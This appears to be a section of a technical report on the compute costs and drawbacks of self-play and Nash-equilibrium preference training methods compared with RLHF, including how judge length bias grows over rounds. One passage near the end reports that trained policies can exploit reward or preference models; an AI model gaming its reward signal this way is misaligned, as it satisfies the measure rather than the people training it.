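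### The costs of self-play

Comparing every pair among K responses takes K(K − 1)/2 judgments, while a reward model needs only K. With SPPO's five responses per prompt, that is 10 judgments instead of 5, or roughly 600,000 for about 60,000 prompts. With 16 responses, it is 120 instead of 16. Each pairwise judgment also involves reading two responses, and checking each pair in both orders doubles the number of judgments.

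This growth is avoidable. Online IPO uses two responses and one comparison per prompt, and SPPO could compare each response with a few random opponents, though its win rates would be noisier. PairRM is also far smaller than the models it trains, so its judgments take little compute. A large judge would need more compute for the extra comparisons, which may not be worthwhile because *RSPO* trained with PairRM did about as well as SPPO trained with an 8-billion-parameter preference model.

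Generating new responses during training takes more compute than training on a fixed dataset. Calandriello and colleagues used 16 Google TPU chips for each online run and eight for each offline run. Their default run of 30,000 steps, with 32 prompts per step and two responses per prompt, generated almost two million responses and took about a day and a half. Standard RLHF also generates new responses throughout training, so the extra compute is a disadvantage compared with ordinary DPO but not with RLHF.

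The extra steps in EGPO and Nash-MD require more computation. Tiapkin and colleagues left both methods out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Much of that time was due to the available software, which for EGPO repeatedly moved the optimizer's data in and out of memory, so better implementations could reduce it.

Repeated rounds can also amplify a judge's biases. If the judge favors long answers, the next model writes more of them, and the longest win again. After three rounds with PairRM, the Snorkel model's answers averaged 2,736 characters and RSPO's 2,286, compared with 1,676 for the original model. The bias comes from the judge rather than the search for an equilibrium, but a policy that wins every comparison under that judge will have learned its bias thoroughly.

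RLHF has drawbacks too. Xiao and colleagues mention unstable training, the complexity of running several stages, and a tendency toward wordy answers. Policies trained with RLHF can also exploit the reward model, and protecting against this with Adv-RM triples the computing time. Nash methods replace the reward model with a preference model, but policies can exploit that too. These methods also need tuning. Calandriello and colleagues tried five KL weights for each of their online methods, and for Nash-MD they also had to choose the mixture.

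Developers can easily try some of these methods in standard software. TRL, an open-source training library, includes the version of Nash-MD that Zhou and colleagues tested, and verl offers SPPO. Their availability doesn't show that the companies behind the leading models train with them. The policies in these comparisons had between 770 million and 8 billion parameters. Calandriello and colleagues named a chat model with more than 100 billion parameters as the next step. At that scale, both the compute needed to generate responses and the benefit of an equilibrium could be quite different.
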